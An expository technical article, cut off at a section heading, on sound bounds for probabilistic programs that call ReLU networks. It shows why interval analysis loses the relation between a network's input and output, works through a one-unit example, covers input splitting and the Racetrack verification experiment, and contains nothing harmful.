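# Keeping the link between a neural network's inputs and outputs when bounding probabilistic programs

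## Probabilistic programs that call neural networks

A probabilistic program draws random values as it runs, and so defines a probability distribution over its results. Statisticians write such programs to model data, and engineers write them to simulate systems that involve chance. Some of these programs call a neural network, a function whose numerical parameters are learned from data. The program passes some of its variables to the network, stores the output in another variable, and continues computing with both the inputs and the output.

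A static analysis works out facts that hold for every possible run of a program, without running it. For a probabilistic program, the interesting facts are ranges (the speed never exceeds 30) and probabilities (a crash happens in at most one run in a thousand). Researchers have mostly built separate tools for ordinary programs and for neural networks, and a probabilistic program that calls a neural network needs both. If the network analysis returns only a range for the output, it loses the connection between that output and the input that produced it. Any later line that uses the input and output together may then get a bound that is too wide, sometimes too wide to be useful.

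### Programs, states and network calls

The core of a probabilistic language is small. *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs with User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops* (Böck and Cito, 2025) uses a language made of assignments, sequences of statements, if statements, while loops, a statement that does nothing, and one unusual item, the sample statement, which sets a variable to a value drawn from a chosen distribution. The paper's first example draws a number p uniformly between 0 and 1, then tosses a coin that gives x = 1 with probability p. If x is 1, the program tosses a second coin with a 25% chance of heads and stores the result in y. Otherwise it tosses one with a 75% chance of heads and stores the result in z. Two runs of this program can therefore execute different lines and set different variables.

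The program state is the list of all variables with their values at one point in a run. An assignment x := E evaluates the expression E in the current state, gives x the resulting value, and leaves the other variables unchanged. A sample statement gives x a randomly drawn value instead. In Böck and Cito's formal account, the random draws form a separate record, called the trace, and the same trace always leads to the same final state. A probabilistic program is thus a deterministic function applied to random inputs. Methods for bounding deterministic functions therefore carry over to it, and the probabilities can be introduced afterwards through the distribution of the draws.

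The practice of calling neural networks in these languages came from machine learning. *Compiling Stan to Generative Probabilistic Languages and Extension to Deep Probabilistic Programming* (2018) extended Stan, a language for statistical models, with a block that imports neural networks written in the deep-learning library PyTorch. Later parts of the program can use the network by name. In one example model, a network called the decoder links a hidden random vector to each observed data point.

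A network call has the form y := N(x), where N is the network and x may stand for several variables. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, add a statement of this kind to an ordinary imperative language and assume that it has no side effects, so the call changes only y. Because x keeps its value, the state after the call contains both x and y, and they cannot vary independently, since y equals N(x) in every run.

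Christakis and colleagues test their analysis on Racetrack, a benchmark from research on automated decision making in which a vehicle must cross a grid to a goal without hitting an obstacle. *Details of the Racetrack Jani Model*, by Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, describes the vehicle's state by its position and velocity vectors. In each round of the main loop, the program either sets the acceleration to zero or gets it from the network, which takes the current state as input. A procedure called Move then computes the next state from both the current state and the acceleration, and the program checks whether the vehicle has crashed or reached the goal. Christakis and colleagues allow at most 50 rounds and leave open which of the two accelerations applies in each. If the network's command instead fails with a known probability, as in the usual form of the benchmark, the simulator is a probabilistic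 program that calls a network in its loop.

Suppose the network has learned to brake near walls. The vehicle is then safe because the network outputs an acceleration away from the wall when the vehicle's position is close to it. Separate ranges for position and acceleration don't capture this link. An analysis of the program alone is even less precise, because it must allow for any network output, including full acceleration into the wall.

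The same pattern is plain in the equation that Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, use for physical systems under neural control:

next(x) = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here x is the state, F describes the physics, u is the network, B is a matrix that feeds the network's output into the right components of the state, ε is a disturbance and δ is the length of a time step. The state appears three times on the right-hand side, but only once inside the network. Akinwande and colleagues let ε be any value from a known set, so their guarantees hold for every disturbance in that set and involve no probabilities. Drawing ε from a distribution would turn each step into a small probabilistic program.

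Some of the demand for guaranteed bounds on such programs comes from AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes judging an AI system against an explicit model of its environment, and describes probabilistic programs, possibly written by language models, as a promising way to express that model. *Provably safe systems* (2023) asks for proofs that the probabilities of undesirable outcomes of such programs are below set limits. The British research agency ARIA funds work in this direction. In *Safeguarded AI*, its programme director Ammann lists an upper bound on the probability of harm for systems that contain neural networks as one of the aims.

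### Feed-forward ReLU networks

The networks here are feed-forward, meaning that values pass through them once, from input to output, with no loops. Each layer takes a vector x, computes Wx + b with a fixed matrix of weights W and a fixed vector b, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each component. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) includes a very small network that computes v = 2x + 1 and then max(0, v). Real networks chain many layers, each with many units, but require no other kind of operation.

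A ReLU network is easy to evaluate at one point but hard to evaluate on a set of points. If the input v of a unit is positive throughout the set, the unit outputs v unchanged, and if v is negative throughout, it outputs 0. In both cases the unit is linear on the set. Unstable units, whose input can have either sign, make the problem hard. Each one splits it into two cases, so k of them can produce up to 2^k combinations, with a different linear function for each. Computing the exact set of outputs of a ReLU network is NP-complete, as Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Verification tools therefore often compute a larger set that contains the true one and is easier to find.

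### Sound bounds and interval arithmetic

For a function f and a set of inputs X, f(X) is the set of all results. A method is sound if the set it returns always contains f(X), though that set may also contain extra points. If the returned set contains no dangerous values, no run can reach one, but if it does contain some, the danger may be real or may come from the approximation. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, call verifiers with this limitation incomplete, because they can fail to prove a property that holds.

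Abstract interpretation, a framework that Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977, organises this kind of calculation. It uses an abstract domain, which is a family of sets that a computer can store compactly, and a rule for each type of program statement that turns one set in the family into another. Each rule has to be proved sound only once. If A contains f(X), then g(A) contains g(f(X)), and a sound rule for g applied to A returns a set that contains both. Repeating this argument covers a program or network of any length.

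Choosing a domain means trading precision against computation, and programs and networks call for different trade-offs. Singh and colleagues point out that classical domains for program analysis, such as general polyhedra, suit networks badly because a network has a huge number of nonlinear steps and usually no loops. Researchers have therefore built new domains for networks, which helps explain why they so often use two analysers instead of one for a program that calls a network.

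The simplest domain is the interval domain. It stores a lower and an upper number for each variable, and nothing about pairs of variables, so that the set it describes is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Its rules are those of interval arithmetic:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| [a, b] + [c, d] | [a + c, b + d] |
| −[a, b] | [−b, −a] |
| [a, b] − [c, d] | [a − d, b − c] |
| λ·[a, b] | [λa, λb] if λ ≥ 0, otherwise [λb, λa] |
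| [a, b]·[c, d] | from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd |
| ReLU([a, b]) | [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)] |

The rule for products uses all four corners because multiplying by a negative number reverses order. In Albarghouthi's example, [−1, 1] times [−3, −2], the corners are 3, 2, −3 and −2, so the product is [−3, 3]. Multiplying only lower by lower and upper by upper would give "[3, −2]", which is not an interval. The rule for ReLU works for any function that never decreases, since the smallest input gives the smallest output.

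These rules are enough to push a box through a whole layer. A positive weight takes the lower bound of its input when the analysis computes a lower bound, and a negative weight takes the upper bound. Lemesle and colleagues, whose tool PyRAT implements this domain among others, split the weight matrix W by sign into a positive part W⁺ and a negative part W⁻. For inputs between the vectors l and u, the bounds on Wx + b are then

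lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The method applies ReLU to both ends of each interval and passes the resulting box to the next layer. This takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

Take two inputs, x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [2, 3], and a layer with two units:

- v = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂). The sum lies in [0 + 2, 2 + 3] = [2, 5], and ReLU leaves it unchanged.
- w = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2). The sum lies in [0 − 3 + 2, 1 − 2 + 2] = [−1, 1], so this unit is unstable, and after ReLU the interval is [0, 1].

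Both intervals are exact, but combining them can still give a loose bound. Let the output be v − 2w. The rules give [2 − 2, 5 − 0] = [0, 5], but the true range is [2, 5]. An output of 0 would require v = 2 and w = 1 in the same run, and v equals 2 only at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 2, where w is 0. The computed interval is sound, but its lower bound is 2 too low.

Computers store most real numbers only approximately, so a rounding error can leave the true value just outside a computed bound. PyRAT handles this by rounding every operation in the direction that widens the bounds. This mode runs only on CPUs, and users can turn it off for speed, so whether a result is sound depends partly on the settings. The worked examples below use exact fractions, so rounding does not affect them.

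### The running program

The following program is about the smallest one in which a network's output meets its own input again:

```
x ~ Uniform(-1, 1)
y := ReLU(x)
d := y - x
event of interest: d > 3/4
```

The first line draws x uniformly between −1 and 1. The second calls the network, a single ReLU unit that is unstable because x can have either sign. The third subtracts the input from the output to give d. We can think of d as the correction that the network applies to x, and of the event as a correction large enough to cause concern.

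With one unit there are only two cases, so the truth is easy to derive by hand. If x ≥ 0, then y = x and d = 0. If x < 0, then y = 0 and d = −x, which is positive. In both cases

d = max(0, −x) = ReLU(−x).

As x rises from −1 to 0, d falls from 1 to 0, and it stays at 0 for all larger x, so the exact range of d is [0, 1]. The event d > 3/4 occurs exactly when x < −3/4, an interval of length 1/4 out of a total of 2. Since x is uniform, the event has probability (1/4)/2 = 1/8.

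The same reasoning gives the whole distribution of d. Half of all runs end with d exactly 0. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, d exceeds t when x lies below −t, which has probability (1 − t)/2. The average value of d is 1/4.

Every method in the following sections has to analyse this program, and comparing its bounds with the exact answers shows how much precision it loses. A sound range for d must contain [0, 1], and a sound upper bound on the probability of the event must be at least 1/8. An upper bound of 1/4, for example, would be sound but twice as high as necessary. Interval arithmetic returns far too wide a range for d, even though its interval for y is exact.

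## Why an interval for the output forgets the input

Interval arithmetic can give a poor answer even for x − x. If x lies in [1, 2], the difference is 0 in every run, but the subtraction rule gives [1 − 2, 2 − 1] = [−1, 1]. Tretiak, Schollmeyer and Ferson (2022), in *Neural network model for imprecise regression with interval dependent variables*, use this example to introduce the dependency problem, the widening that occurs when an analysis treats several uses of one unknown as separate unknowns. For a general interval [a, b], the rule gives [a − b, b − a], which is twice as wide as the interval for x. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) explains that the rule computes all differences x₁ − x₂ in which x₁ and x₂ vary separately over the interval. The result is sound, but it includes cases such as x₁ = 1 and x₂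 = 2, which no run can produce.

The same loss occurs when a program stores an intermediate result and later combines it with an input used to compute it. Take x in [2, 4], y in [3, 5] and w := x + y, so w lies in [5, 9]. The expression w − x equals y, but interval arithmetic gives [5 − 4, 9 − 2] = [1, 7]. No variable occurs twice in w − x, but w was computed from x, and the interval for w does not record that dependence. A network call has the same structure whenever a later line uses the network's input and output together.

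In the running program, x lies in [−1, 1] and the rule for ReLU gives [0, 1] for y. The last assignment then gives

d = y − x in [0 − 1, 1 − (−1)] = [−1, 2],

three times as wide as the exact range [0, 1]. A value of −1 would need y = 0 and x = 1 in the same run, and a value of 2 would need y = 1 and x = −1. The network outputs 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, so neither can happen.

The interval [−1, 2] contains values on both sides of 3/4, so the analysis cannot rule out that every run triggers the event d > 3/4, or that none does. Its bound on the probability is therefore the uninformative [0, 1], while the true probability is 1/8. The exact range of d also contains values on both sides of 3/4, so even that range would give no better bound for this event. For the event d > 1, however, the exact range is enough to prove that the probability is 0, while [−1, 2] still gives only the bound [0,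 1].

### What the interval domain keeps

After the call y := N(x), with x anywhere in a set X, the possible pairs of values form the set

J = {(x, N(x)) : x in X}.

The interval domain can store only boxes, so it has to replace J by a box that contains it. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, give the formula for the smallest one: it is the product of the set's ranges along each axis. If X is a box and the network has one output, the smallest box around J is therefore X × N(X), which pairs every possible input with every possible output. (If the network has several outputs, the box also drops the links among them.)

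If a later line computes g(x, y), the true set of results is g(J), but the best any analysis can do from the box alone is g(X × N(X)). The loss in precision is the set of results in g(X × N(X)) that are not in g(J).

In the running program, J is a bent line that goes from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (1, 1). The box is the whole rectangle [−1, 1] × [0, 1]. Over the rectangle, y − x is smallest at the corner (1, 0) and largest at the corner (−1, 1), and neither corner is on the line. Knowing that y ≥ x in every run would be enough to raise the lower bound on d from −1 to 0, but the interval domain cannot express that relation.

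Because [0, 1] is the exact range of y, even a verifier that always found the network's true minimum and maximum output would return the same interval, and d would still come out as [−1, 2]. For d := y − x, the width that a box analysis reports is always the width of the interval for y plus the width of the interval for x. A better network verifier can reduce only the width of the interval for y.

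De Angelis (2022), in *Exact bounds on the amplitude and phase*, gives the same explanation for interval arithmetic in general. The possible pairs of an input and its result fill only part of the box formed by their intervals, but the interval rules treat every pair in the box as possible. If no variable occurs twice in an expression, this is correct and the computed range is exact, as Moore proved in 1966 for continuous functions.

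Moore's theorem suggests fixing this by rewriting the expression so that each variable occurs once. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) compares two forms of one function on [−1, 1]. The form (x + 1)² gives the exact range [0, 4], while the expanded form x² + 2x + 1 gives [−1, 4]. The same fix works for the running program, where d = ReLU(−x) gives [0, 1] directly. But in a trained network, the input feeds every unit of the first layer, and nobody knows a general way to combine these uses into one.

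### Wrapping, relaxation and correlation

Three other effects are easy to mistake for the dependency problem, and each calls for a different remedy.

The wrapping effect is the growth that occurs when an analysis stores a tilted set as an upright box and starts the next step from that box. Moore's classic example, which *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) revisits, is a rotating square. Turning a square of width 0.1 eight times by 45 degrees brings it back to where it started, and the exact set never grows. An analysis that draws a new upright box after each turn multiplies the width by √2 each time, so it ends with a width of 0.1 × 16 = 1.6. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) reports that such growth can be exponential in the number of steps even when the exact set stays small.

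Wrapping and dependency are closely related. One turn by 45 degrees produces the new coordinates (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2. Each uses x and y once, so each interval is exact, and the error enters only because the next turn starts from the whole box. If we instead write two turns as a single formula, the first coordinate is ((x + y) + (y − x))/2, which is just y, but interval arithmetic doubles its width because x and y occur twice. De Angelis treats "wrapping effect" as another name for the dependency problem. It is more useful to keep the names separate, using "dependency" for repeated uses of an unknown and "wrapping" for the growth from boxing a set again and again. Both occur at a network call. Replacing J by X × N(X) is a wrapping step, and the error it introduces appears as a dependency problem on the next line that uses x and y together.

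Relaxation error arises inside the network, when an analysis replaces a nonlinear operation such as ReLU with a simpler enclosure. Suppose a quick analysis had returned [−1/4, 5/4] for y. The range for d would then be [−5/4, 9/4], with a width of 3.5. A better network verifier could tighten y to [0, 1], which would reduce the width of d to 3 but no further. Of the 2.5 units of excess width in the first range, relaxation accounts for 0.5 and the lost link between input and output for 2. The running program itself has no relaxation error.

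Statistical correlation is different, since it measures how far two random quantities tend to rise and fall together along a straight line. In the running example, the correlation between x and y is 2/√5, or about 0.89. This isn't enough to derive a sound range for d, because the same correlation is possible even if x is −1 and y is 1 in rare runs. The program excludes such runs because y is a function of x.

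A function's output can also have no correlation with its input. A network with two hidden units can compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. If x is uniform on [−1, 1], the correlation between x and |x| is exactly 0, because the contributions of positive and negative x cancel. Yet losing the link still loosens the bound just as much as before, since |x| − x is never negative but the box analysis gives −1 as its lower bound. The correlation depends on the distribution of x, while the set J depends only on which values of x are possible.

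A box allows every combination of x and y and assigns no probabilities, so it is sound and does not imply that x and y are statistically independent. Assuming independence would be an error. In the running program, d ≤ 0 holds in half of all runs. If we draw y from its correct distribution but independently of x, the probability of y − x ≤ 0 is only 3/8. Using 3/8 as an upper bound would be worse than using a loose bound, because the true probability is higher.

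### Shared inputs, products and feedback

The link can matter even if the program never reads x again. Suppose a program calls the same network twice, setting y₁ := ReLU(x) and y₂ := ReLU(x), and then computes y₁ − y₂. The result is always 0, but the intervals give [−1, 1]. Programs that compare a network with a smaller copy of it, or pick the highest of several scores, have this form.

In *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, Ranzato and Zanella (2019) give an example in which an analysis finds each class's possible scores exactly but still can't tell which class wins. A support vector machine is another kind of learned classifier, and the one in the example computes three scores from the same input and picks the class with the highest. One input produces the scores 3, −1 and 2, and a second produces 1, −1 and 0.5, so the first class wins both times. An analysis that collects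 the scores separately for each class gets the exact sets {1, 3}, {−1} and {0.5, 2}. It can no longer rule out a win for the third class, because 2 is greater than 1, even though those two scores come from different inputs. The example uses no intervals and approximates no functions, so it is good evidence that the loss of information comes from separating the results and not from imprecise arithmetic.

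Tretiak and colleagues meet a similar problem when they fit a straight line to data known only as intervals. The slope and the intercept both depend on the same data, so the possible pairs fill only part of the rectangle formed by their two ranges. Using the whole rectangle includes lines that no data within the intervals could produce, which makes the predicted ranges too wide.

When a program multiplies an output by its own input, interval analysis can fail to determine the sign of the result. Let p := x·y in the running program. For negative x the product is 0, and for positive x it is x², so p lies in [0, 1]. But the corner rule applied to [−1, 1]·[0, 1] gives [−1, 1]. Such products are common in mechanics, where force times velocity is power. If x is a velocity in [−1, 1] and a controller applies the force u = −x, the power is −x², which is never positive, so the controller never adds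 energy to the system. Separate intervals for u and x allow a power of +1, so an analysis that uses them cannot show this.

Feedback is probably the most important case in practice, because the program adds the network's output to the state the network just read. For example, if the update is next(x) = x + u(x)/2 with u(x) = −x, each step halves x, so [−1, 1] shrinks to [−1/2, 1/2]. Using separate intervals for x and u(x)/2 gives [−1, 1] + [−1/2, 1/2] = [−3/2, 3/2], so the interval grows even though the state converges to 0.

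Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, show that the loss can be total. Their example has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and the linear controller u = −3x₁ − 3x₂. The second variable changes at the rate x₁ − 2x₂ + u. They look for an invariant box |x₁| ≤ ξ₁, |x₂| ≤ ξ₂, which the system never leaves once inside. Many such boxes exist, and the system would settle at the origin even without a controller.

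Suppose the analysis uses only the range of u over the box. At the point x₁ = 0, x₂ = ξ₂ on the upper edge, it must allow for u = 3ξ₂, which the controller outputs at the opposite point, on the lower edge. The rate of change would then be −2ξ₂ + 3ξ₂ = ξ₂, which is positive, so the state would leave the box. The same argument applies to boxes of every size and shape, so the analysis cannot confirm that the state stays inside any of them, even with the exact range of u.

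Substituting the formula for u gives the rate −2x₁ − 5x₂ instead, and every box with ξ₁/ξ₂ between 1/2 and 5/2 is invariant. Jafarpour and colleagues also compute a separate range for u on each edge of the box. This keeps part of the link, since x₂ is fixed on the upper edge, and it shows that boxes with ratios between 1/2 and 5/4 are invariant. They describe using only the full range as treating the controller as an adversary, free to choose the worst output at every state. *ReachNN* (2019) makes the same criticism of earlier tools that passed output intervals directly into the analysis of a physical system.

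### Splitting the input

The standard remedy within interval arithmetic is input splitting, which cuts X into cells, runs the whole program on each cell, and takes the union of the results. Within a small cell, x and y vary little, so false combinations of them loosen the bounds less.

Suppose we cut [−1, 1] into n equal cells, where n is even. Each cell then has width h = 2/n, and 0 lies on a boundary between two cells.

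- On a cell [a, a + h] to the left of 0, the network outputs exactly 0. The range for d is [−a − h, −a], which is exact, and together these cells give [0, 1].
- On a cell [a, a + h] to the right of 0, y has the same interval as x. The subtraction gives [−h, h], although the true value of d is 0. This is x − x again.

The union over all cells is [−2/n, 1]:

| Number of cells | Range for d |
|---|---|
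| 1 | [−1, 2] |
| 2 | [−1, 1] |
| 8 | [−1/4, 1] |
| 20 | [−1/10, 1] |
| 200 | [−1/100, 1] |

With two cells, the upper bound is exact and the network is linear on each cell, so the remaining error in the lower bound does not come from nonlinearity. The lower bound is −2/n for n cells, so reducing the error to 0.01 takes 200 cells, and reducing it to 0.001 takes 2,000. Because −2/n is always below 0, no finite number of cells is enough to prove that d is never negative.

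In the (x, y) plane, splitting replaces the one large rectangle around the bent line with a chain of small ones. The rectangles on the left have no height, and those on the right are squares of side 2/n that lie along the diagonal. Their total area is 2/n, down from 2 for the original rectangle. The chain approaches the line slowly as n grows, but each square always has two corners off the line.

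This rate is typical. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* states that, in general, the error of plain interval evaluation shrinks in proportion to cell width. With two inputs, Harapanahalli and colleagues split the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] into 1,024 equal cells, 32 along each side. One of their test functions is (x₁ + x₂)² in expanded form, x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂². On the whole square, interval arithmetic gives [−2, 4], while the true range is [0, 4]. Splitting the square raises the lower bound to about −0.24, so a thousandfold increase in work reduces the error by a factor of about eight.

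Splitting becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. If each of k inputs needs 200 cells, a full grid has 200 to the power k of them: 40,000 for two inputs, 8 million for three and 1.6 billion for four. Describing a vehicle's position and velocity in the plane already takes four inputs, and at one millisecond per cell, analysing that grid would take more than 18 days. The analysis could save work by splitting only where necessary. In the running example, one cell is enough for the whole left half, which reduces the total from 200 to 101, but the worst case is still exponential in the number of inputs.

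Information about slopes can reduce the count much further. The mean value form, which Tretiak and colleagues use in their own method, encloses a function f on a cell X with midpoint c by

f(c) + F′·(X − c),

where F′ is an interval that contains every slope of f on the cell. In the running program we can apply it to d as a function of x. On the cell [−1, 0] the slope is −1 and the midpoint value is 1/2, so the form gives 1/2 − [−1/2, 1/2] = [0, 1]. On [0, 1] the slope and the midpoint value are both 0, so the form gives 0. Two cells now yield the exact range, where plain intervals needed 200 for an error of 0.01.

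Knowing the sign of the slope can be enough. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so the slope of d = ReLU(x) − x is between −1 and 0, and d never increases with x. Its range therefore runs from 0, at x = 1, to 1, at x = −1, and no splitting is necessary. Both methods work because they use the slope of y − x as a whole, which preserves the link between y and x. However, they require more information from the network analysis than a range for y, and the sign argument fails when the slope of the combined function changes sign.

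### When the loss is harmless

For many programs, keeping only the interval for the output loses no precision. If a program checks whether y exceeds a limit and never uses x again, or overwrites x before reading it, its result depends only on N(X), so the exact range of y is enough. This also requires that the program not use anything else computed from x, including other network outputs. Otherwise the analysis can lose precision, as it does with the two identical calls.

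Using the input again can also be harmless, if J contains the corners of the box where the later expression is smallest and largest. If the running program ended with s := x + y instead, the intervals would give [−1, 1] + [0, 1] = [−1, 2], which is the exact range of s. The sum is smallest at (−1, 0) and largest at (1, 1), and the program can reach both points. The box gives exact bounds whenever the output never falls as the input rises and the later expression never falls as either of them rises. The expression y − x does fall as x rises, and its extremes are at the other two corners, (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which the program cannot reach.

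The box tends to be too wide for controllers. A controller that stabilises a system generally has an output that falls as the state rises, and the program then adds the two. The better the controller corrects deviations, the more the box overstates the range of the next state.

A loose range can also be good enough if the limit is far away. The interval [−1, 2] proves that d never exceeds 10, just as the exact range does. But for limits between 1 and 2, only the exact range proves safety.

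## How program analysers and network analysers exchange results

In a real tool, the box X × N(X) appears at the interface between the program analyser and the network analyser. Christakis and colleagues built such an interface and stated its rule formally, so we can find the step where the link between input and output is lost. In their method, neuro-aware program analysis, the program analyser works through the code as usual until it reaches a network call. It then runs a network analyser on the inputs possible at that line and continues with the outputs it gets back. In a loop, it does this on every pass.

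### The rule for a network call

Let d be the program analyser's description of all states possible just before a call o := nn(i₁, ..., iₙ). The simplest sound rule keeps d but forgets everything about o, which allows the network to output any value at all. Christakis and colleagues use a more precise rule with five steps:

1. Project d onto the inputs i₁, ..., iₙ, dropping every other variable.
2. Convert the result into the network analyser's domain.
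3. Run the network analysis on it.
4. Go back to d, forget the old value of o, and keep everything else.
5. Convert the network analyser's result into the program's domain and intersect it with the state from step 4.

In the running program, the interval domain bounds x by [−1, 1]. Steps 1 and 2 pass this interval to the network analyser, and step 3 returns [0, 1] for y. Step 4 leaves x in [−1, 1] and y unrestricted, so the intersection in step 5 is the rectangle [−1, 1] × [0, 1]. The next line of the program, d := y − x, then gives d the range [−1, 2], as before.

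Any loss must come from what the two domains can store and from the conversions between them, because the five steps lose nothing when both analysers can store any set exactly. Let S be the set of possible pairs (x, z) before the call, where x stands for the network's inputs and z for all other variables. Step 4 yields every triple (x, z, y) with (x, z) in S and y arbitrary, and step 5 adds the condition y = N(x). The intersection is therefore the set of triples with (x, z) in S and y = N(x), which is exactly the set of states after the call. The projection can drop z without harm because step 4 keeps the link between z and x, and the condition y = N(x) connects y to both.

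### Three places where links vanish

The first place a relation can be lost is on the way into the network analyser. If the program's domain relates two inputs but the network analyser accepts only boxes, the conversion drops that relation. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1], and a program sets z := x and passes both variables to a network that computes ReLU(x − z). The output is always 0, but even an exact network analysis on the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] gives [0, 2].

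Variables that the network doesn't read keep their links to the inputs in step 4, but these links help to bound y only if the network analyser's result still relates y to the inputs. If the program sets z := x and then y := ReLU(x), the constraint y ≥ x would imply y ≥ z, but the interval [0, 1] for y would not relate y to z.

The next loss occurs at the end of the network analysis. Christakis and colleagues use two existing network analysers, ERAN and DeepSymbol, which both track linear relations as they work through the layers. However, the program analyser receives only intervals for the outputs. The relations make these intervals tighter, but the interface discards the relations themselves, even when they describe well how the outputs depend on the inputs.

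The conversion back into the program's domain can lose more precision. Christakis and colleagues give the example of a network that chooses a vehicle's next move, coded as a number from 0 to 7. If the analysis finds that only moves 1 and 7 are possible, a domain with one interval per variable must store [1, 7], which adds five moves that the network never makes. They warn of "a fatal loss of precision" and report that it occurred in their experiments. A constraint such as y ≥ x would also be lost, because the interval domain cannot store it. The paper's formal condition on the conversions requires only that converting a set and then converting it back gives a set that contains the original, which guarantees soundness but does not limit the loss.

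Christakis and colleagues apply the same rule to reads from fixed arrays, which their program analyser would otherwise handle poorly. In their example, the array holds 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and the index lies between 0 and 6. The analysis looks up each entry, collects the set {0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8} and returns [0, 8], which is enough to prove that the entry is below 13. If a later line subtracted the index from the entry, the true result would lie between −1 and 2, but the intervals would give [0, 8] − [0, 6] = [−6, 8]. Every lookup is exact, so all of the excess comes from returning only a range of entries, without linking each entry to its index.

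### The Racetrack experiment

The Racetrack program is about 400 lines of C. Its network has four fully connected layers, with 14 inputs, 9 outputs and 64 ReLU units in each hidden layer. The inputs include the vehicle's position, its velocity and its distances to goals and obstacles. The outputs are confidence values for the possible accelerations, and the controller normally applies the acceleration with the highest value. The C code uses only integers, so an interface layer scales them to floating-point numbers for the network analysis. The layer also translates the output intervals into a list of possible accelerations.

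Christakis and colleagues analysed the program with Crab, an analyser for the low-level code that compilers produce from C. They ran it with a domain called Boxes, which can store Boolean combinations of intervals, such as "x is in this interval or in that one". They joined Crab to either DeepSymbol or ERAN and tested 26 variants of the program, which differ in the map, in how well the network was trained, and in two kinds of noise. Environment noise sometimes replaces the network's acceleration with zero, except close to obstacles. Network noise allows any acceleration whose confidence could exceed a threshold, even if another acceleration has higher confidence.

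The tool runs a separate analysis for each start cell on the map. It tries to prove that the vehicle reaches the goal within 50 rounds. If it can't, it tries to prove that the vehicle never crashes. Crab on its own, with the network's output left unrestricted, proved neither property for any start cell. Replacing Boxes with Polyhedra, a relational domain that stores linear constraints between variables, made no difference because the call to the network returned no constraints for Polyhedra to use.

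With the network analysis included, the results for well-trained networks were:

| Map | Network analyser | Goal proved, environment noise | Only crash avoidance proved | Goal proved, network noise | Average time per start cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | DeepSymbol | 216 | 1 | 170 | 14 min 53 s |
| Small | ERAN | 214 | 7 | 181 | 8 min 11 s |
| Big | DeepSymbol | 455 | 0 | 109 | 18 min 55 s |
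| Big | ERAN | 459 | 4 | 131 | 16 min 42 s |
| Ring | DeepSymbol | 499 | 6 | 195 | 11 min 33 s |
| Ring | ERAN | 485 | 71 | 203 | 18 min 18 s |

The third and fourth columns show the number of start cells under environment noise that stops within three cells of an obstacle. The times are for the same setting. The fifth column is for network noise with a threshold of 0.25.

Under environment noise, the combined tool proved that the vehicle reaches the goal from the vast majority of start cells, and the choice of network analyser made little difference. Under network noise, it proved this for far fewer cells. With DeepSymbol, the count on the big map fell from 455 to 109. Lost precision may not explain the whole drop, because a noisier vehicle may crash more often, and the tool marks a cell the same way whether the danger is real or the proof failed. ERAN did slightly better than DeepSymbol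 on all three maps under network noise, where the upper bound on each confidence value directly determines which accelerations the program has to consider.

In another set of variants, the controller looks ahead by simulating up to three further network calls before each move, and it reverses the acceleration if the simulation ends in a crash. On the small map, with a moderately trained network, three extra calls raised the average time per start cell from about 28 minutes to 1 hour 47 minutes. The tool proved some cells safe only with lookahead. It also proved a few safe with one extra call but not with three, and Christakis and colleagues attribute the failures with three to the greater complexity. This is consistent with the transfer rule, since each simulated call uses inputs computed from earlier outputs, and the analysis can lose the link between the network's inputs and outputs at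 each one.

### How boxes and separate starts replace the missing relation

These are good results for a tool whose network analysis returns only intervals. They are possible partly because a list of boxes can approximate the relation between a network's inputs and outputs. Suppose the vehicle is either 1 or 5 cells from a wall, and the network brakes at distance 1 and accelerates at distance 5. Separate sets for distance and action allow four combinations, including acceleration at distance 1. A disjunction of two boxes can store only the two that occur, "distance 1 and brake" or "distance 5 and accelerate".

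The domain can store this pairing, but the analyser has to create it by treating the two distances as separate cases. If the network analysis covers both distances at once and returns "brake or accelerate", the intersection in step 5 again allows all four combinations, even in the Boxes domain.

Running one analysis per start cell separates the cases at the beginning of the program. The first network input is then a single point x, so the box around the input and its output contains only the pair (x, N(x)) and loses no information. Environment noise creates further cases by allowing up to two accelerations per round, which gives up to 2^50 (about 10^15) paths over 50 rounds. Many of these paths lead to the same states, and the analyser works on sets of states instead of following each path. Because the program's variables are integers, those states are isolated points that small boxes can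 enclose separately.

This is input splitting at its limit, with one point per cell, and it works because Racetrack is discrete, unlike the running program. Even small maps need hundreds of separate analyses, each taking roughly 8 to 19 minutes. If the starting velocity could also vary, every combination of position and velocity would need its own analysis.

For Racetrack, disjunctions probably work better than linear relations. The program uses the network's output to select one of a few accelerations, and a straight line describes such a selection poorly. A straight line better describes a network that outputs a steering angle or a force, because its output varies continuously with its input.

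### The same break in control-system verifiers

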